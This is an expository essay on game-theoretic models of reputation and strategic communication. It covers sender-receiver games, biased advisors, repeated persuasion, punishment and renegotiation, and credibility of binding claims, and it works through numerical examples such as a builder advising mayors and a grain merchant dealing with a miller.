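An occasional liar can take a long time to expose. A sender whose information is wrong 20 per cent of the time, and who lies in 8 per cent of reports, makes false statements 24.8 per cent of the time. Over 52 reports, that sender would make about thirteen false statements and an honest one about ten. A receiver who knew both rates and initially put the probability that the sender was honest at 0.8 would lower it to 0.73 after those reports, and would typically need about 200 to lower it to 0.5. If the sender lied half the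 time, about six reports would be enough.

A few errors, or even slightly more than expected, are therefore poor evidence of bad faith. The receiver can learn more from when the errors occurred. Suppose a sender made three high-stakes statements and all three proved false. The probability of this is 0.2³, or 0.008, for an honest sender and 0.8³, or 0.512, for a strategic sender who always lies at high stakes. Those three errors alone would lower a reputation from 0.8 to 0.06.

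Exposure also requires the receiver to find out what was true. In *Mutual Reputation and Trust in a Repeated Sender–Receiver Game* (Lukyanov 2025), the receiver must pay to check a statement. An unchecked statement does not change the sender's reputation, a statement found to be true raises it, and a statement found to be a lie reduces it to zero. Receivers check less as the sender's reputation grows. A long record can therefore contain few checked claims, with the fewest in the recent period, when the sender had the most to gain from lying.

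The evidence used to judge a sender must also be independent of the sender. *Learning about analysts* (Rüdiger and Vigier, 2019) models a stock analyst whose recommendations affect the prices and trades that the market uses to judge analysts. Once the analyst's reputation is high enough, informed traders follow the recommendation whatever they privately think of the analyst, so the market can't learn anything about the analyst's ability from their orders. There is always an equilibrium in which the market eventually learns the analyst's ability. But if the weaker analyst knows enough about the asset and no trader knows too much about the analyst, there is also an equilibrium in which the market never identifies the weaker analyst.

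### Advice that makes the advisor look biased

In Bénabou and Laroque's model, the honest journalist always tells the truth. Morris asks whether an advisor who shares the listener's aims but is free to lie would do the same. One of his examples is a foreign policy analyst during the Cold War who favoured better relations with Cuba but didn't want to seem soft on communism. The recommendation might be sound, but policymakers would take it as a sign of the analyst's sympathies.

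Morris's game has two periods, each built like Ettinger and Jehiel's two-state game, so the decision maker's action is again the probability they assign to state 1. The advisor, though, sees only a signal of the state, which is right with a probability between ½ and 1. The state becomes public after the decision maker acts. Like the decision maker, a good advisor wants the action to be as close to the state as possible. A biased advisor always wants a high action. For example, an investment advisor with surplus stock to sell wants clients to buy it whatever its prospects.

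In the last period the advisor has no reason to protect a reputation. In the informative equilibrium, a good advisor reports the signal and a biased one always announces "1", so a "0" can only come from a good advisor. If signals are right three times in four, the decision maker responds to "0" with an action of 0.25. The response to "1" rises with the advisor's reputation, from 0.53 at a reputation of 0.2 to 0.58 at 0.5 and 0.75 at 1. Both kinds of advisor therefore want to enter this period with a good reputation, the biased one to push the action up and the good one so that the decision maker responds more to accurate advice.

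We assume for now that the good advisor reports truthfully in the first period. The biased advisor must then announce "1" more often than the good one. If he did not, announcing "1" would not hurt his reputation, so he would always announce it, which contradicts the assumption that he announces it no more often than the good advisor. So the biased advisor announces "1" after every signal of 1 and after some signals of 0.

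This makes "1" suspicious whatever the state turns out to be. When the state is 1, a good advisor announces "1" only if the signal was right, which happens three times in four. A biased advisor announces it more often, in all those cases and some of the others. So when the decision maker hears "1" and then sees state 1, the advisor's reputation falls even though the advice was correct. By the same reasoning, "0" raises the advisor's reputation even when it proves wrong.

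The following table applies Morris's formulas to an advisor with a starting reputation of 0.5 and signals that are right three times in four. The columns differ in how much more the biased advisor cares about the second decision than about the first.

| | Equal weight | Second decision weighs 10 times as much | Second decision weighs 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that a biased advisor announces "1" after a signal of 0 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
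| Reputation after "1" proves true | 0.429 | 0.477 | 0.498 |
| Reputation after "1" proves false | 0.200 | 0.350 | 0.480 |
| Reputation after "0", true or false | 1.000 | 0.584 | 0.507 |

When the two decisions matter equally, only a good advisor gives advice that goes against a biased advisor's interest, so giving it proves good faith. When the second decision matters 100 times as much, biased advisors give such advice on the first almost as readily as good advisors do, so it raises the advisor's reputation by less than one percentage point.

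### When concern for reputation leaves no information

So far the good advisor has told the truth, but after a signal of 1, the good advisor in the first column has a reason to lie. Honest advice will leave a reputation of 0.429 or 0.200, while a false "0" will leave a perfect one. The lie makes the present decision worse but makes the decision maker listen next time. If the biased advisor weighs the two decisions equally, the good advisor stops being reliably truthful once he weighs the second decision about twelve times as heavily as the first.

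Beyond that point the good advisor may mix truth and lies, so the advice still carries some information. But Morris proves that if the second decision matters enough to the good advisor, the first-period advice conveys no information. A good advisor who cares this much about the future will announce "1" only if doing so barely hurts their reputation, which requires good and biased advisors to behave almost identically. If "1" barely hurts their reputation, though, the biased advisor will always announce it. The two then no longer behave alike, so babbling is the only equilibrium left.

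The result seems odd because an advisor who cares more about proving good faith can usually do so more easily. An advisor who could make the decision, instead of recommending one, could prove good faith by acting so cautiously that no biased advisor would do the same. Unlike such an action, an announcement has no fixed downside. As good advisors announce "0" more often, decision makers pay less attention to it, so a false "0" does less harm and becomes easier to justify.

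Morris calls this loss of candour the *political correctness effect*. It works against the discipline and sorting effects, the two benefits of judging advisors by their record introduced in the previous section. In the first column of the table, the benefit comes entirely from sorting, because biased advisors always send the message they favour and "0" identifies a good advisor. In the last column, it comes almost entirely from discipline. Both benefits disappear when concern for reputation leads to babbling, and the decision maker would then have done better in the first period by promising to forget the advice, if that promise had been credible.

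The damage is limited. Morris notes that information disappears only when the present decision is unimportant relative to the later one, which is when losing it does the least harm. Reputation also can't bias the decision on average, because the decision maker allows for the advisor's caution. In all three columns of the table, a good advisor who weighed the two decisions as the biased one does would still tell the truth. Truth-telling fails in these examples only when the good advisor cares much more about the future than the biased one does. A longer relationship may not help. Morris gives a case with endless repetition in which even an extremely patient good advisor won't always be truthful if the biased one is very impatient.

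This shading depends on several assumptions. The decision maker must know which way a biased advisor would lean. Honest senders can speak freely in Sobel's and Bénabou and Laroque's models, where hostile senders have no favourite message. The same is true in Morris's game if biased advisors are equally likely to lean either way, though with more than two possible messages good advisors would tend to choose ones near the middle. The advisor's information must also be imperfect and impossible to prove. An advisor who could later show what the signal was would not need to shade the advice. Finally, an advisor who dislikes lying for its own sake has a reason to be candid that doesn't weaken as listeners stop paying attention, and is more likely to be distinguishable from a biased one.

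The direction of each statement in an advisor's record matters as well as its accuracy. A cautious record may come from a good advisor whose signals favored caution, a good advisor hiding unwelcome signals, or a biased advisor saving influence for later. An advisor who sometimes gave suspicious-looking advice that proved right will have a worse reputation than one who avoided such advice, though the first may have been more candid.

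The grain merchant would presumably like to sell every load as dry. If moisture readings are at all uncertain, each "damp" report is weak evidence that the merchant is honest, and weaker still if the merchant could see the large contract coming. In the negotiation, a self-interested merchant prefers to claim that the private agreement exists. Suppose three merchants in ten have such an agreement, that honest merchants mention one only if it exists, and that self-interested merchants always do. A miller who had put the probability that the merchant is honest at 0.8 should lower it to 0.55 on hearing the claim, and should put the probability that the agreement exists at 0.68.

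## Theory: how patience, punishment and the order of stakes limit betrayal

Sobel's enemy knows which period is decisive and has no use for a reputation after it. Many relationships have no known last period. A supplier or a ratings agency expects to make more announcements after the next one, however important the next one is, so a lie always puts some future income at risk. That risk can keep a sender truthful even when the receiver knows the sender is self-interested.

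### What one lie costs

*Persuasion for the Long-Run* (Best and Quigley, 2016) gives an example that allows an exact calculation. A builder needs the mayor's permission for a project. One project in three is good for the city, and only the builder knows which. The mayor gains 1 by approving a good project, loses 1 by approving a bad one and gets nothing by refusing. The builder gains 1 from any approval. In a single round the builder would recommend every project, so the mayor would learn nothing and refuse.

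Now let the builder propose a new project every period to a series of mayors. Each mayor serves one term and can look up every earlier recommendation and how the project turned out. The mayors follow the builder's recommendations until a recommended project proves bad, and from then on they refuse everything. An honest builder earns 1/3 a period on average. Recommending a bad project earns 1 today but forfeits that 1/3 in every later period. With a discount factor of δ, the later periods are worth δ/(3(1 − δ)) today, so the builder stays honest if

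δ/(3(1 − δ)) ≥ 1,

which requires a discount factor of at least 3/4. More generally, a sender resists a lie that would gain *g* if *g* is no larger than δ*v*/(1 − δ), where *v* is what the receiver's trust adds to the sender's income in an average period. The discount factor includes the chance that the relationship ends as well as impatience. A builder who values next period at 0.98 of this one, and whose firm has a 5 per cent chance of closing each period, has an effective discount factor of about 0.93.

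At a discount factor of 0.9, the mayors' future trust is worth 3 to the builder. The builder will therefore report honestly on a single project worth up to three ordinary ones, but would lie about a bad project worth 20 unless the discount factor were at least about 0.984. A mayor can calculate this too, and so should ignore the builder's recommendation on the large project, even after a hundred accurate recommendations on ordinary ones. The next mayor can trust the builder on ordinary projects again, because the condition for honesty still holds there.

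A sender is less tempted to lie about a large project if others like it will follow. At a discount factor of 0.95, the mayors' future trust is worth 6.3 to the builder when all later projects are ordinary, so the builder would lie about a project worth 20. If one project in eight were worth 20, the average project would be worth 3.4 and future trust would be worth 21.4, so the builder would be honest about large projects too.

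The condition also assumes that receivers discover every lie. If they discover only one in four, the builder with a discount factor of 0.9 expects to lose 0.75 by lying and will lie even about ordinary projects. Future trade therefore does little to discourage the grain merchant from lying about a private agreement that the miller may never see.

Finally, the relationship must have no known end. If everyone knew that the builder would retire after the tenth project, nothing would deter a lie about the tenth, so the mayor would ignore that recommendation. The builder would then have no trust to protect at the ninth, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier project. In Sobel's model, trust can survive a known end only because the receiver thinks the sender may be a friend.

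### When both sides would rather forgive

The threat to stop listening is weak because carrying it out hurts both sides. Kivinen and Kuzmics's main example is the politician in the television comedy *Yes Minister*, who can't dismiss a senior official and has no other source of information. For such relationships, they look for equilibria that are *weakly renegotiation-proof*. In such an equilibrium, play never reaches a point where both players would prefer to switch to what the equilibrium prescribes at some other point. Permanent silence after a lie fails this test because both would rather return to the honest phase.

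Their simplest game has the same conflict as the builder's, but with one permanent mayor. The mayor gets 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one. If the builder is always honest, the mayor earns 1 and the builder earns 1/3 on average. If the builder stays silent, the mayor refuses everything, which is right two times in three, so the mayor earns 2/3 on average and the builder earns nothing.

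The mayor will carry out a punishment willingly only if the mayor does at least as well during it as before the lie. A mayor who always decides correctly earns 1, and can earn 1 during the punishment only by continuing to believe everything the builder says, which would let the builder keep lying. For a punishment to be credible, the mayor must therefore accept less than 1 in normal times.

Kivinen and Kuzmics calculate that the mayor can be right with a probability close to 5/6, but not equal to it. In the limiting case, the builder tells the truth, and the mayor follows the recommendation three-quarters of the time and approves the project regardless the rest of the time. The mayor is then right with probability 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/3, or 5/6, and the builder gets approval half the time. After a lie, the mayor follows recommendations half the time and refuses regardless the other half. The mayor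 is still right with probability 5/6, and so has no reason to end the punishment early. A builder who kept lying would get approval half the time, no better than before. The mayor cannot reach 5/6 because at exactly these figures the punishment just fails to deter lying.

More patience doesn't remove this ceiling. Kivinen and Kuzmics prove that the receiver's payoff stays a fixed distance below the payoff from full honesty at every discount factor. They assume only that each state has its own best action for the receiver and that the sender would sometimes prefer another of those actions. The proof assumes that each player sees the other's whole strategy after every round, including the probabilities it assigns to each action, but the theorem still holds if the players see only the state, the message and the action.

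The same compromise can take the form of tolerated lies. The builder could recommend every good project and a quarter of the bad ones, while the mayor approves every recommendation and pretends to believe it. Both would earn the same as before. A few false statements in a long record may therefore be part of an arrangement that suits both sides. A perfectly clean record may mean that the receiver has been rewarding honesty in some other way, as when a regular customer accepts slightly high prices from a seller whose advice is reliable.

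The receiver's loss can be modest. In Crawford and Sobel's game, with the truth spread evenly between 0 and 1, an uninformed receiver expects a loss of 0.083. However strong the sender's bias, there is a renegotiation-proof equilibrium that cuts this to about 0.017, which preserves four-fifths of the benefit of full honesty. The pressure to forgive should also be weaker if the receiver can consult someone else. A miller with several grain merchants to choose from gives up little by refusing to deal with one.

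### How much lying future trust can support

Best and Quigley instead ask how much a patient builder can gain by lying some of the time. As a benchmark, they consider a builder who can commit to a policy before learning whether the project is good. The most profitable policy is to recommend every good project and half of the bad ones. A recommended project is then good with probability 1/2, just enough for the mayor to approve it. The builder gets approval for two projects in three, twice as many as an honest builder, and the mayors gain nothing on average.

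A builder with only a reputation to protect can't match this, however patient. To lie about some bad projects and tell the truth about others, the builder must find the two equally profitable, so a later punishment must cancel any immediate profit from a lie. The builder would therefore lose nothing by telling the truth every time, which earns at most 1/3 a period.

Lying can still occur in such an equilibrium, and play then alternates between trust and distrust. In normal periods the builder recommends half of the bad projects, and after each lie the mayors stop listening for a while. At a discount factor of 0.9, a break of just under four periods exactly cancels the gain from lying. A lie occurs in one of every three normal periods on average, so normal phases last three periods on average. The builder earns no more than an honest builder would, and the mayors gain nothing, compared with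 1/3 per period if the builder were honest.

Best and Quigley's general theorem is that repetition gives a patient sender the full benefit of commitment only if the best committed strategy is honest. They call a strategy honest if the sender always sends the same message when it has the same private information. An honest sender can be vague, as when an agency reports only whether a risk is above or below some level, but it can't choose at random between a truth and a lie. Receivers who later learn the facts can check whether a sender has kept to an honest strategy, but they can't tell from a single false recommendation whether the builder is lying about half of the bad projects, as promised, or about all of them.

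The builder can solve this problem with a coin and a cup. Before each recommendation, the builder shakes the coin under the cup and looks at it without showing the mayor. The builder recommends a bad project only if the coin shows heads. After deciding, the mayor lifts the cup and records the result. A recommended project still has a one-in-two chance of being bad, but later mayors can check whether the builder followed the rule, and they need to punish only lies told when the coin showed tails. A patient builder then gets approval for two projects in three, the same share as with full commitment.

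If the mayors see only imperfect evidence about a project's quality, they will sometimes punish an honest recommendation, which can leave the sender worse off. Best and Quigley suggest an intermediary, such as an online marketplace, that judges a sender over many dealings and shows receivers only a grade. A sender would still tell most of its lies near the start of each review period, because it prefers earlier profits. The intermediary must therefore hide from receivers how far along the review period is, or early receivers would not trust the grade.

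### When every sender has a reason to lie

The theories of reputation in the earlier sections mostly rely on an honest type who is never tempted. *Trust and Betrayals* (Pei 2020) removes this type. A seller meets a series of buyers, each of whom buys at most once and knows how every earlier sale turned out. If the buyer doesn't trust the seller, both get nothing. If the buyer does, the seller earns 1 by serving badly and 1 − θ by serving well, where θ is the seller's private cost of good service. This cost lies between 0 and 1, so every seller would rather serve badly once trusted, but prefers serving well to losing the sale.

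The buyer gains *b* from good service and loses *c* from bad service, and therefore trusts the seller only if the probability of good service is at least γ = *c*/(*b* + *c*). If buyers knew the seller's cost, the seller could earn at most 1 − θ a period on average. When they don't, a very patient seller's highest equilibrium payoff is approximately

(1 − γθ) × (1 − θ₁)/(1 − γθ₁),

where θ₁ is the lowest cost that buyers consider possible. The first factor is what the seller would earn by committing to serve well with probability γ, just often enough to keep the buyers' trust. The second is less than 1 and reflects the fact that even the lowest-cost seller can't commit.

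For example, let *b* and *c* be equal, so γ is 1/2, and let the seller's cost be either 0.2 or 0.6. The second factor is 0.8/0.9, or 0.89. A high-cost seller can earn 0.7 × 0.89, or 0.62, compared with 0.40 if buyers knew the cost and 0.70 with full commitment. A low-cost seller earns 0.80 whether or not buyers know the cost. Sellers earn these payoffs of 0.62 and 0.80 if, on average, they provide good service in 44 per cent of periods, provide bad service in 44 per cent and make no sale in 11 per cent.

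The lowest cost matters because the seller who has it has no better type to imitate, and so can't gain from the buyers' uncertainty. If high-cost sellers could serve badly more often without losing trust, the low-cost seller would copy them and earn more than 0.80, which is impossible in equilibrium. Raising the lowest possible cost from 0.2 to 0.5 would cut the high-cost seller's payoff from 0.62 to 0.47. The formula doesn't depend on the proportion of low-cost sellers, as long as that proportion is above zero and the seller is patient enough. The formula describes the best equilibrium for the seller, but there is also an equilibrium in which buyers never trust anyone.

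In the equilibrium that Pei constructs to reach these payoffs, sellers repeatedly build up and run down their reputations. A seller's reputation here is the probability buyers assign to the seller being the lowest-cost type. In one example that fits the construction, reputation starts at 0.5. The low-cost seller serves well with probability 0.51 and the high-cost seller with probability 0.49, so buyers expect good service half the time and are just willing to trust. Good service raises the reputation to 0.51. Bad service lowers it to 0.49, and good service in the next sale brings it back up to 0.499. Bad service damages reputation far less than a lie does in Sobel's model, because even the low-cost seller sometimes serves badly.

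When buyers are almost sure they face the low-cost seller, a high-cost seller is certain to serve badly. The low-cost seller still serves well often enough to make trust worthwhile on average. A high-cost seller is therefore most likely to betray the next buyer when its reputation is very high.

Frequent bad service eventually uses up the seller's opportunities to profit from the buyers' uncertainty, so the learning phase always ends in finite time. Its expected length grows without limit as the seller becomes more patient. After it ends, buyers withhold trust in some periods, and the seller serves well whenever they offer it.

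Pei cites studies of online markets in which one recent negative rating had no significant effect on the sales or prices of a seller with many positive ratings. This is consistent with gradual changes in reputation, but Pei's explanation isn't the only possible one. Buyers would react the same way if they attributed the bad rating to an honest mistake, as in Bénabou and Laroque's model.

Pei (2020), in *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost*, applies the same idea to a sender like the builder. Lying now has a psychological cost *c*, which the receivers don't know but which is always less than the gain of 1 from approval. If a fraction *p* of projects is good, with *p* below 1/2, and *c*₁ is the highest cost that receivers consider possible, a patient sender can earn up to about

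*p* × [1 + (*c*₁ − *c*)/(2*p* + *c*₁(1 − 2*p*))].

When one project in three is good, a builder whose lying cost is 0.2 can earn at most 1/3 if the mayors know that cost. If they think the cost might be 0.8, the same builder can earn about 0.55, close to the 0.60 available with full commitment. The mayors' uncertainty about the lying cost therefore gives the builder much of the benefit that the coin and cup would provide. Pei objects to that device because a sender would have to reveal the private random draw truthfully afterwards, against its own interest. This problem doesn't arise if a mayor lifts the cup in person, but few real advisers work with anything so easy to inspect.

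Adding truly ethical senders, whose cost of lying exceeds the benefit, doesn't always help other senders. If receivers think such a sender might exist, moderately ethical senders can imitate one. They then need a better payoff to stay with their own strategy, which limits how often they can lie. Less scrupulous senders have fewer chances to lie without standing out, so they may earn less than they would if receivers ruled out truly ethical senders.

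### Letting the stakes grow

A receiver who controls the stakes can use the one-lie condition to deter lies. At a discount factor of 0.9, the builder would lie about a bad project worth 20. The mayor could instead approve the project in seven phases, each worth less than 3, and check how each phase turned out before approving the next. A lie about any phase would then gain the builder less than 3 and forfeit future trust worth at least 3.

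Steadily rising stakes also encourage honesty, because future projects are always larger than the current one. If each project were 10 per cent larger than the one before, the builder's condition would become 1.1 × δ ≥ 3/4. A builder with a discount factor of 0.7, who would lie at constant stakes, would now tell the truth. This works only if the growth has no known end. Once the projects stopped growing, this builder would start lying and the mayors would stop listening. If everyone could foresee that moment, the builder would have no future trust to protect just before it, and so would lie then too. The same reasoning would apply to each earlier project, so honesty would fail from the start, as it does before a known retirement. Rising stakes with a known end can support cooperation only if one side is unsure what kind of partner it has.

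Atakan and colleagues analyse such a case. Unlike in Sobel's model, the sender's preferences are known and the receiver may have a hidden bias. For example, a manufacturer who knows the state of demand recommends prices to a retailer who may have different aims. The state is 0 or 1, and the sender wants the receiver's action to match it. An unbiased receiver wants the same, but a biased one wants an action higher by *b*. The sender sees each action and stops giving information to a receiver who has acted on the bias. A biased receiver may therefore act against its preferences for a while to keep learning the truth.

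The sender and receiver divide a fixed total stake among a known number of periods. Each player's loss is the squared distance from its preferred action, multiplied by the period's stake. A biased receiver loses *b*² per unit of stake today by acting like an unbiased one, and ¼ per unit later if it has no information. With two periods, these losses are equal if the second stake is 4*b*² times the first. In a longer relationship, each stake is 4*b*² times the previous one.

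The stakes therefore rise when *b* is greater than ½, and faster for a larger bias, but fall when *b* is less than ½. Atakan and colleagues are less confident about the second case because it depends on the sender refusing to inform a receiver who has shown a small bias, even though both would benefit from honest communication. Kivinen and Kuzmics find the same weakness in the threat of silence.

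It makes little difference who sets the stakes. If the receiver sets them and departs from the expected path, the sender concludes that the receiver is biased, so both kinds of receiver keep to the path. Both sides also prefer to spread the total stakes over as many periods as possible, provided that neither minds waiting.

In one example, there are ten periods, *b* is 1 and the receiver is biased with probability 0.9. Each stake is four times the one before, so the last period carries 75 per cent of the total and the first six together carry only 0.4 per cent. In the equilibrium that is best for the sender, a biased receiver behaves perfectly in the first six periods, so the sender learns nothing and the probability that the receiver is unbiased stays at 0.1. Biased receivers sometimes reveal their bias in the next three periods. If the receiver behaves perfectly in those too, the probability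 rises to 0.125, 0.25 and then 0.5, which is the sender's belief on entering the last period.

The small early stakes keep a biased receiver cooperative without revealing its bias. The sender prefers this because, if it discovered the bias at the start, it could no longer communicate usefully and would face biased actions throughout. It therefore makes sense to start a relationship with small stakes, even though, as with Sobel's sender, good conduct when stakes are small is weak evidence about conduct when they are larger.

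Raising the stakes gradually can help more when either partner can betray the other and a betrayal ends the relationship. Atakan and colleagues contrast their model with two by Joel Watson, from 1999 and 2002, in which starting small allows two trustworthy partners to cooperate indefinitely. A miller who wants to use larger orders as a test would have to increase them while the merchant still had a real reason to cheat, and be able to find out whether the merchant had cheated.

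## Theory: announcements about one's own action and claims to be bound

A merchant who promises to deliver a miller's larger order can still break that promise. Fudenberg and colleagues ask when a record of kept promises makes the next promise credible.

The main example is a firm that sells to a series of consumers, each of whom appears once. In every period the firm's costs are equally likely to be low or high, and only the firm knows which. It announces whether it will supply high or low quality, and then chooses which to supply while the consumer decides whether to buy. The consumer gains 2 from buying high quality and loses 3 from buying low quality, and so buys only if the probability of high quality is at least 3/5. The firm earns 2 from selling low quality. It earns 1 from selling high quality when costs are low, and loses 1 when they are high.

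A firm known for always supplying high quality would earn nothing on average. A firm known for keeping its word could announce high quality only when costs are low, and would earn ½ per period. When costs are high, it would make no sale but would avoid the loss.

Each consumer hears the current announcement and knows when the firm kept its word in the past, but not what it had promised. The honest type chooses the announcements that suit it and carries them out whenever it can, while the strategic type can break its word.

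### Why a perfect record of promises can be worthless

Suppose the firm can always supply either quality. In one equilibrium, both types announce low quality, supply it and never sell anything. Consumers believe that only a strategic firm would announce high quality, and that it would then supply low quality. A firm that announced high quality and delivered it would lose at least 1, because nobody would buy, and would only add another kept promise to a record with no broken ones. Because both types behave the same way, consumers learn nothing about the firm's type even after a hundred kept promises.

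A little uncertainty about what the firm can do rules out this equilibrium. For example, a contractor may fall ill and be unable to do good work, or an inspection may force a firm to supply high quality. Honest firms must then sometimes announce high quality, so consumers can't treat the announcement as proof that the firm is strategic. A consumer who still refuses to buy must expect the firm to break its word, and the firm can prove that expectation wrong by keeping it.

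In a simplified version of the argument, both types announce high quality in every period and the firm's reputation starts at 0.05. A consumer refuses to buy only if the probability of high quality is below 0.6. By Bayes' rule, delivering high quality after a refusal therefore multiplies the firm's reputation by at least 1/0.6 (about 1.67). Five such deliveries raise it above 0.64, and consumers must then buy, because the probability that the firm is honest is enough to put the probability of high quality above 0.6. In the original example, if the firm can supply only high quality 1 per cent of the time and only low quality another 1 per cent, Fudenberg and colleagues calculate that a very patient firm can expect at least 0.46 a period in any equilibrium.

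The reasoning builds on *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1989), which proved that a patient player does almost as well as if it could commit itself, provided others see some chance that it is already committed. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) stresses that this result requires a player who expects, with high probability, a very long future. Losing five sales matters little to a firm that expects thousands, but a short-lived firm may never make more than five.

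### Kept promises that don't build trust

A sender may not know, when it announces an action, whether it will be able to take it. In 1992 the manufacturer Lincoln Electric promised to share its domestic profits with its workers, but losses abroad wiped out the surplus. Such accidents can lower a reputation unfairly. If 1 per cent of the promises made by most honest firms prove impossible to keep, an honest firm with a rate of 2 per cent will look less honest than they do. Fudenberg and colleagues show that a patient firm can still profit from a reputation for honesty if it usually knows, when it makes a promise, what it will be able to do.

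More surprisingly, the result can fail when consumers can see every past promise and action, because they may then judge a firm by what it promised as well as by whether it kept its word. In one example, a strategic firm that could commit itself would earn almost 2 a period, but there is an equilibrium in which it earns only 1.75. At some points in that equilibrium, strategic firms promise high quality and deliver it twice as often as honest firms do, so consumers who see a firm do this halve their odds that it is honest. In this model, a true report about the world can't damage a reputation in this way, because there is only one true report to make in each period and honest senders always make it.

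A reputation for keeping promises doesn't help a receiver who can't tell which promised action would benefit them. Suppose a mechanic always announces which repair will be done and then does it, but only the mechanic knows which repair the car needs. A customer who can't infer the right repair from the announcement has no reason to hire the mechanic, however many promises the mechanic has kept. Fudenberg and colleagues construct an equilibrium of this kind, in which consumers never trust the firm and never learn its type.

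### What receivers learn when they give way

When a promise falls due, the miller learns whether the merchant kept it, but the miller can test the merchant's claim to be bound only by refusing to pay 300. Levine and Fudenberg qualify their theorem by noting that when one player moves before the other, different strategies may produce the same observable behaviour. A miller who pays 300 therefore cannot tell whether the merchant would have accepted 280.

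In Kreps and Wilson's best-known model, a series of threats can go untested for this reason. A chain store faces possible competitors in one market after another. A competitor earns nothing if it stays out, but if it enters, it earns ½ when the store gives way and loses ½ when the store fights. An ordinary store would rather give way than fight, but does best if the competitor stays out. Competitors think there is a 0.1 probability that the store is a tough type that prefers fighting.

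If there are twenty competitors, the first seventeen stay out because even an ordinary store would probably fight to protect its reputation. Kreps and Wilson point out that nobody learns anything about the store when nobody enters, so the eighteenth competitor still puts the probability of a tough store at 0.1. With so few markets left, an ordinary store would fight only one time in three, so this competitor enters. If the store fights, the remaining competitors raise their probability that it is tough to 0.25.

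The same thing happens when parties settle lawsuits. Lee and Liu (2013), in *Gambling Reputation*, model a firm that faces a series of claimants and privately knows whether courts tend to favour it. Suppose courts would award an average of 40 against a strong firm and 100 against a weak one, and a trial costs the claimant 15. By their formula, claimants settle for 40 once they think the probability that the firm is strong is above 1 − 15/60, or 0.75. Both kinds of firm accept, so claimants stop learning which kind they face. At somewhat lower reputations, every case goes to court, and the verdicts raise or lower the firm's reputation.

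Lee and Liu's real-world example is the drug company Merck, which lost its first case in 2005, with a verdict of $253 million, but kept going to trial. It won most of the later cases and then settled another 27,000 for $4.85 billion, or about $180,000 each. In terms of the model, the trials built Merck's reputation, and the far more numerous settlements added nothing to it.

Bayes' rule gives the general result. Suppose an honest sender makes a binding claim in a given encounter with probability *h* and a strategic sender with probability *s*. If a sender with reputation *r* makes *n* such claims and the receivers give way every time, the reputation becomes

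*r* *h*ⁿ / [*r* *h*ⁿ + (1 − *r*) *s*ⁿ].

The formula leaves out the receivers' decisions to give way because these depend on what the receivers believe, not on whether the sender is really bound. If both types make such claims equally often, *h* and *s* cancel and the reputation stays at *r*, however long the list. If strategic senders make them more often, each accepted claim lowers the reputation. A receiver who counts every accepted claim as true mistakes the receivers' caution for evidence of the sender's honesty.

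Public promises don't have this problem when everyone can see whether they are kept. Krellner and Han (2025), in *Words are not Wind*, simulate a population in which pairs may commit to cooperate before playing a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Observers judge players only on what they do after committing, which is enough to sustain cooperation even though observers sometimes misperceive those actions. Players who commit and then cheat soon lose their reputations, while those who never commit keep whatever reputation they started with because nobody judges them. A sender whose binding claims always succeed is in a similar position, except that its unchanged reputation also keeps winning it concessions.

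How much a test reveals also depends on how tempting it was to fail. In *Collateral and Reputation in a Model of Strategic Defaults*, Lukyanov (2023) considers borrowers who pledge an asset, such as a house, against a loan. When the price of the asset is high, strategic borrowers repay as reliably as honest ones, so repayment doesn't show whether a borrower is honest. When the price is very low, every strategic borrower defaults and hands over the asset, so anyone who repays must be honest. At prices in between, strategic borrowers sometimes repay, so repayment improves a borrower's reputation but doesn't prove honesty.

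### Whether anyone is really bound

A claim to be bound is not very credible if hardly anyone is ever bound. In Adolph and Wolfstetter's *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1996), the tough chain store has no taste for fighting but can bind itself in advance to a plan, for instance through contracts that reward its managers for fighting. Other stores can only announce a plan, which is cheap talk. Competitors learn of the plan with a small chance of misunderstanding it.

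In every equilibrium, all competitors enter and no store fights. If a bound store planned to fight in any market, there would be a last such market. An unbound store would have announced the same plan and copied the bound store's behaviour up to that point, so competitors would have learned nothing and would still think the store was probably unbound. The competitor in that market would therefore enter. A store that foresaw this would not bind itself to fight there, so a bound store never plans to fight.

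The small chance of misunderstanding matters because, in equilibrium, competitors already know which plan a bound store would choose. If they hear of a different one, they assume they misheard. A store that binds itself to a tougher plan therefore doesn't change what competitors believe. *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) reached the same conclusion for a simpler game with known types, in which even slight noise removes the advantage of moving first.

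This is a fragile argument for dismissing every binding claim. Adolph and Wolfstetter exclude randomized plans, and they acknowledge that in the simpler game such plans allow another equilibrium in which commitment keeps its value. Their store also chooses whether to bind itself, but a merchant who inherited an agreement from a former partner is bound whether or not the miller believes it, and can't undo the agreement if the miller doesn't. With such a sender, the receiver needs to know how common these agreements are.

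### A game of chicken

In chicken, two drivers race towards each other. Each hopes that the other will swerve, and the worst outcome for both is that neither does. A patent dispute can have the same structure. The following example applies the ideas above, but its payoffs are illustrative and are not taken from a published model.

The sender's negotiator announces that the board has already voted to go to trial unless the receiver pays, and that nobody can reverse the vote. Paying costs the receiver 2. If the receiver refuses and the board has not voted, the sender gives way and the receiver gains 3. If the receiver refuses and the sender is bound, the trial costs the receiver 10.

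Let *p* be the probability that the sender is bound. Refusing is worth 3(1 − *p*) − 10*p*, or 3 − 13*p*, so the receiver should pay if

3 − 13*p* < −2,

which means that *p* must exceed 5/13, or about 0.38. The receiver should therefore pay even when the claim is more likely to be false than true, because a trial is so much worse than paying.

Now suppose that honest senders are bound 30 per cent of the time and claim to be bound only then, while strategic senders are never bound and always claim to be. If the sender's reputation before the claim is *r*, the probability that the claim is true is

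0.3*r* / (0.3*r* + 1 − *r*).

The receiver should pay only if the probability that the claim is true exceeds 5/13, which requires a reputation *r* above 0.68. At a reputation of 0.8, the probability is 0.55, so the receiver should pay. At 0.6, it is 0.31, so the receiver should refuse.

A sender's claim to be bound is less believable than the sender is in general, because honest senders seldom have reason to make it. The table shows how much this difference depends on how often honest senders are really bound.

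| How often honest senders are bound | Reputation needed before the receiver should pay | Probability that the claim is true if the reputation is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| 30% | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| 10% | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.04 |

If the receiver took the sender's reputation of 0.8 as the probability that the claim was true, the receiver would pay in every row, but paying would be a mistake in the last two.

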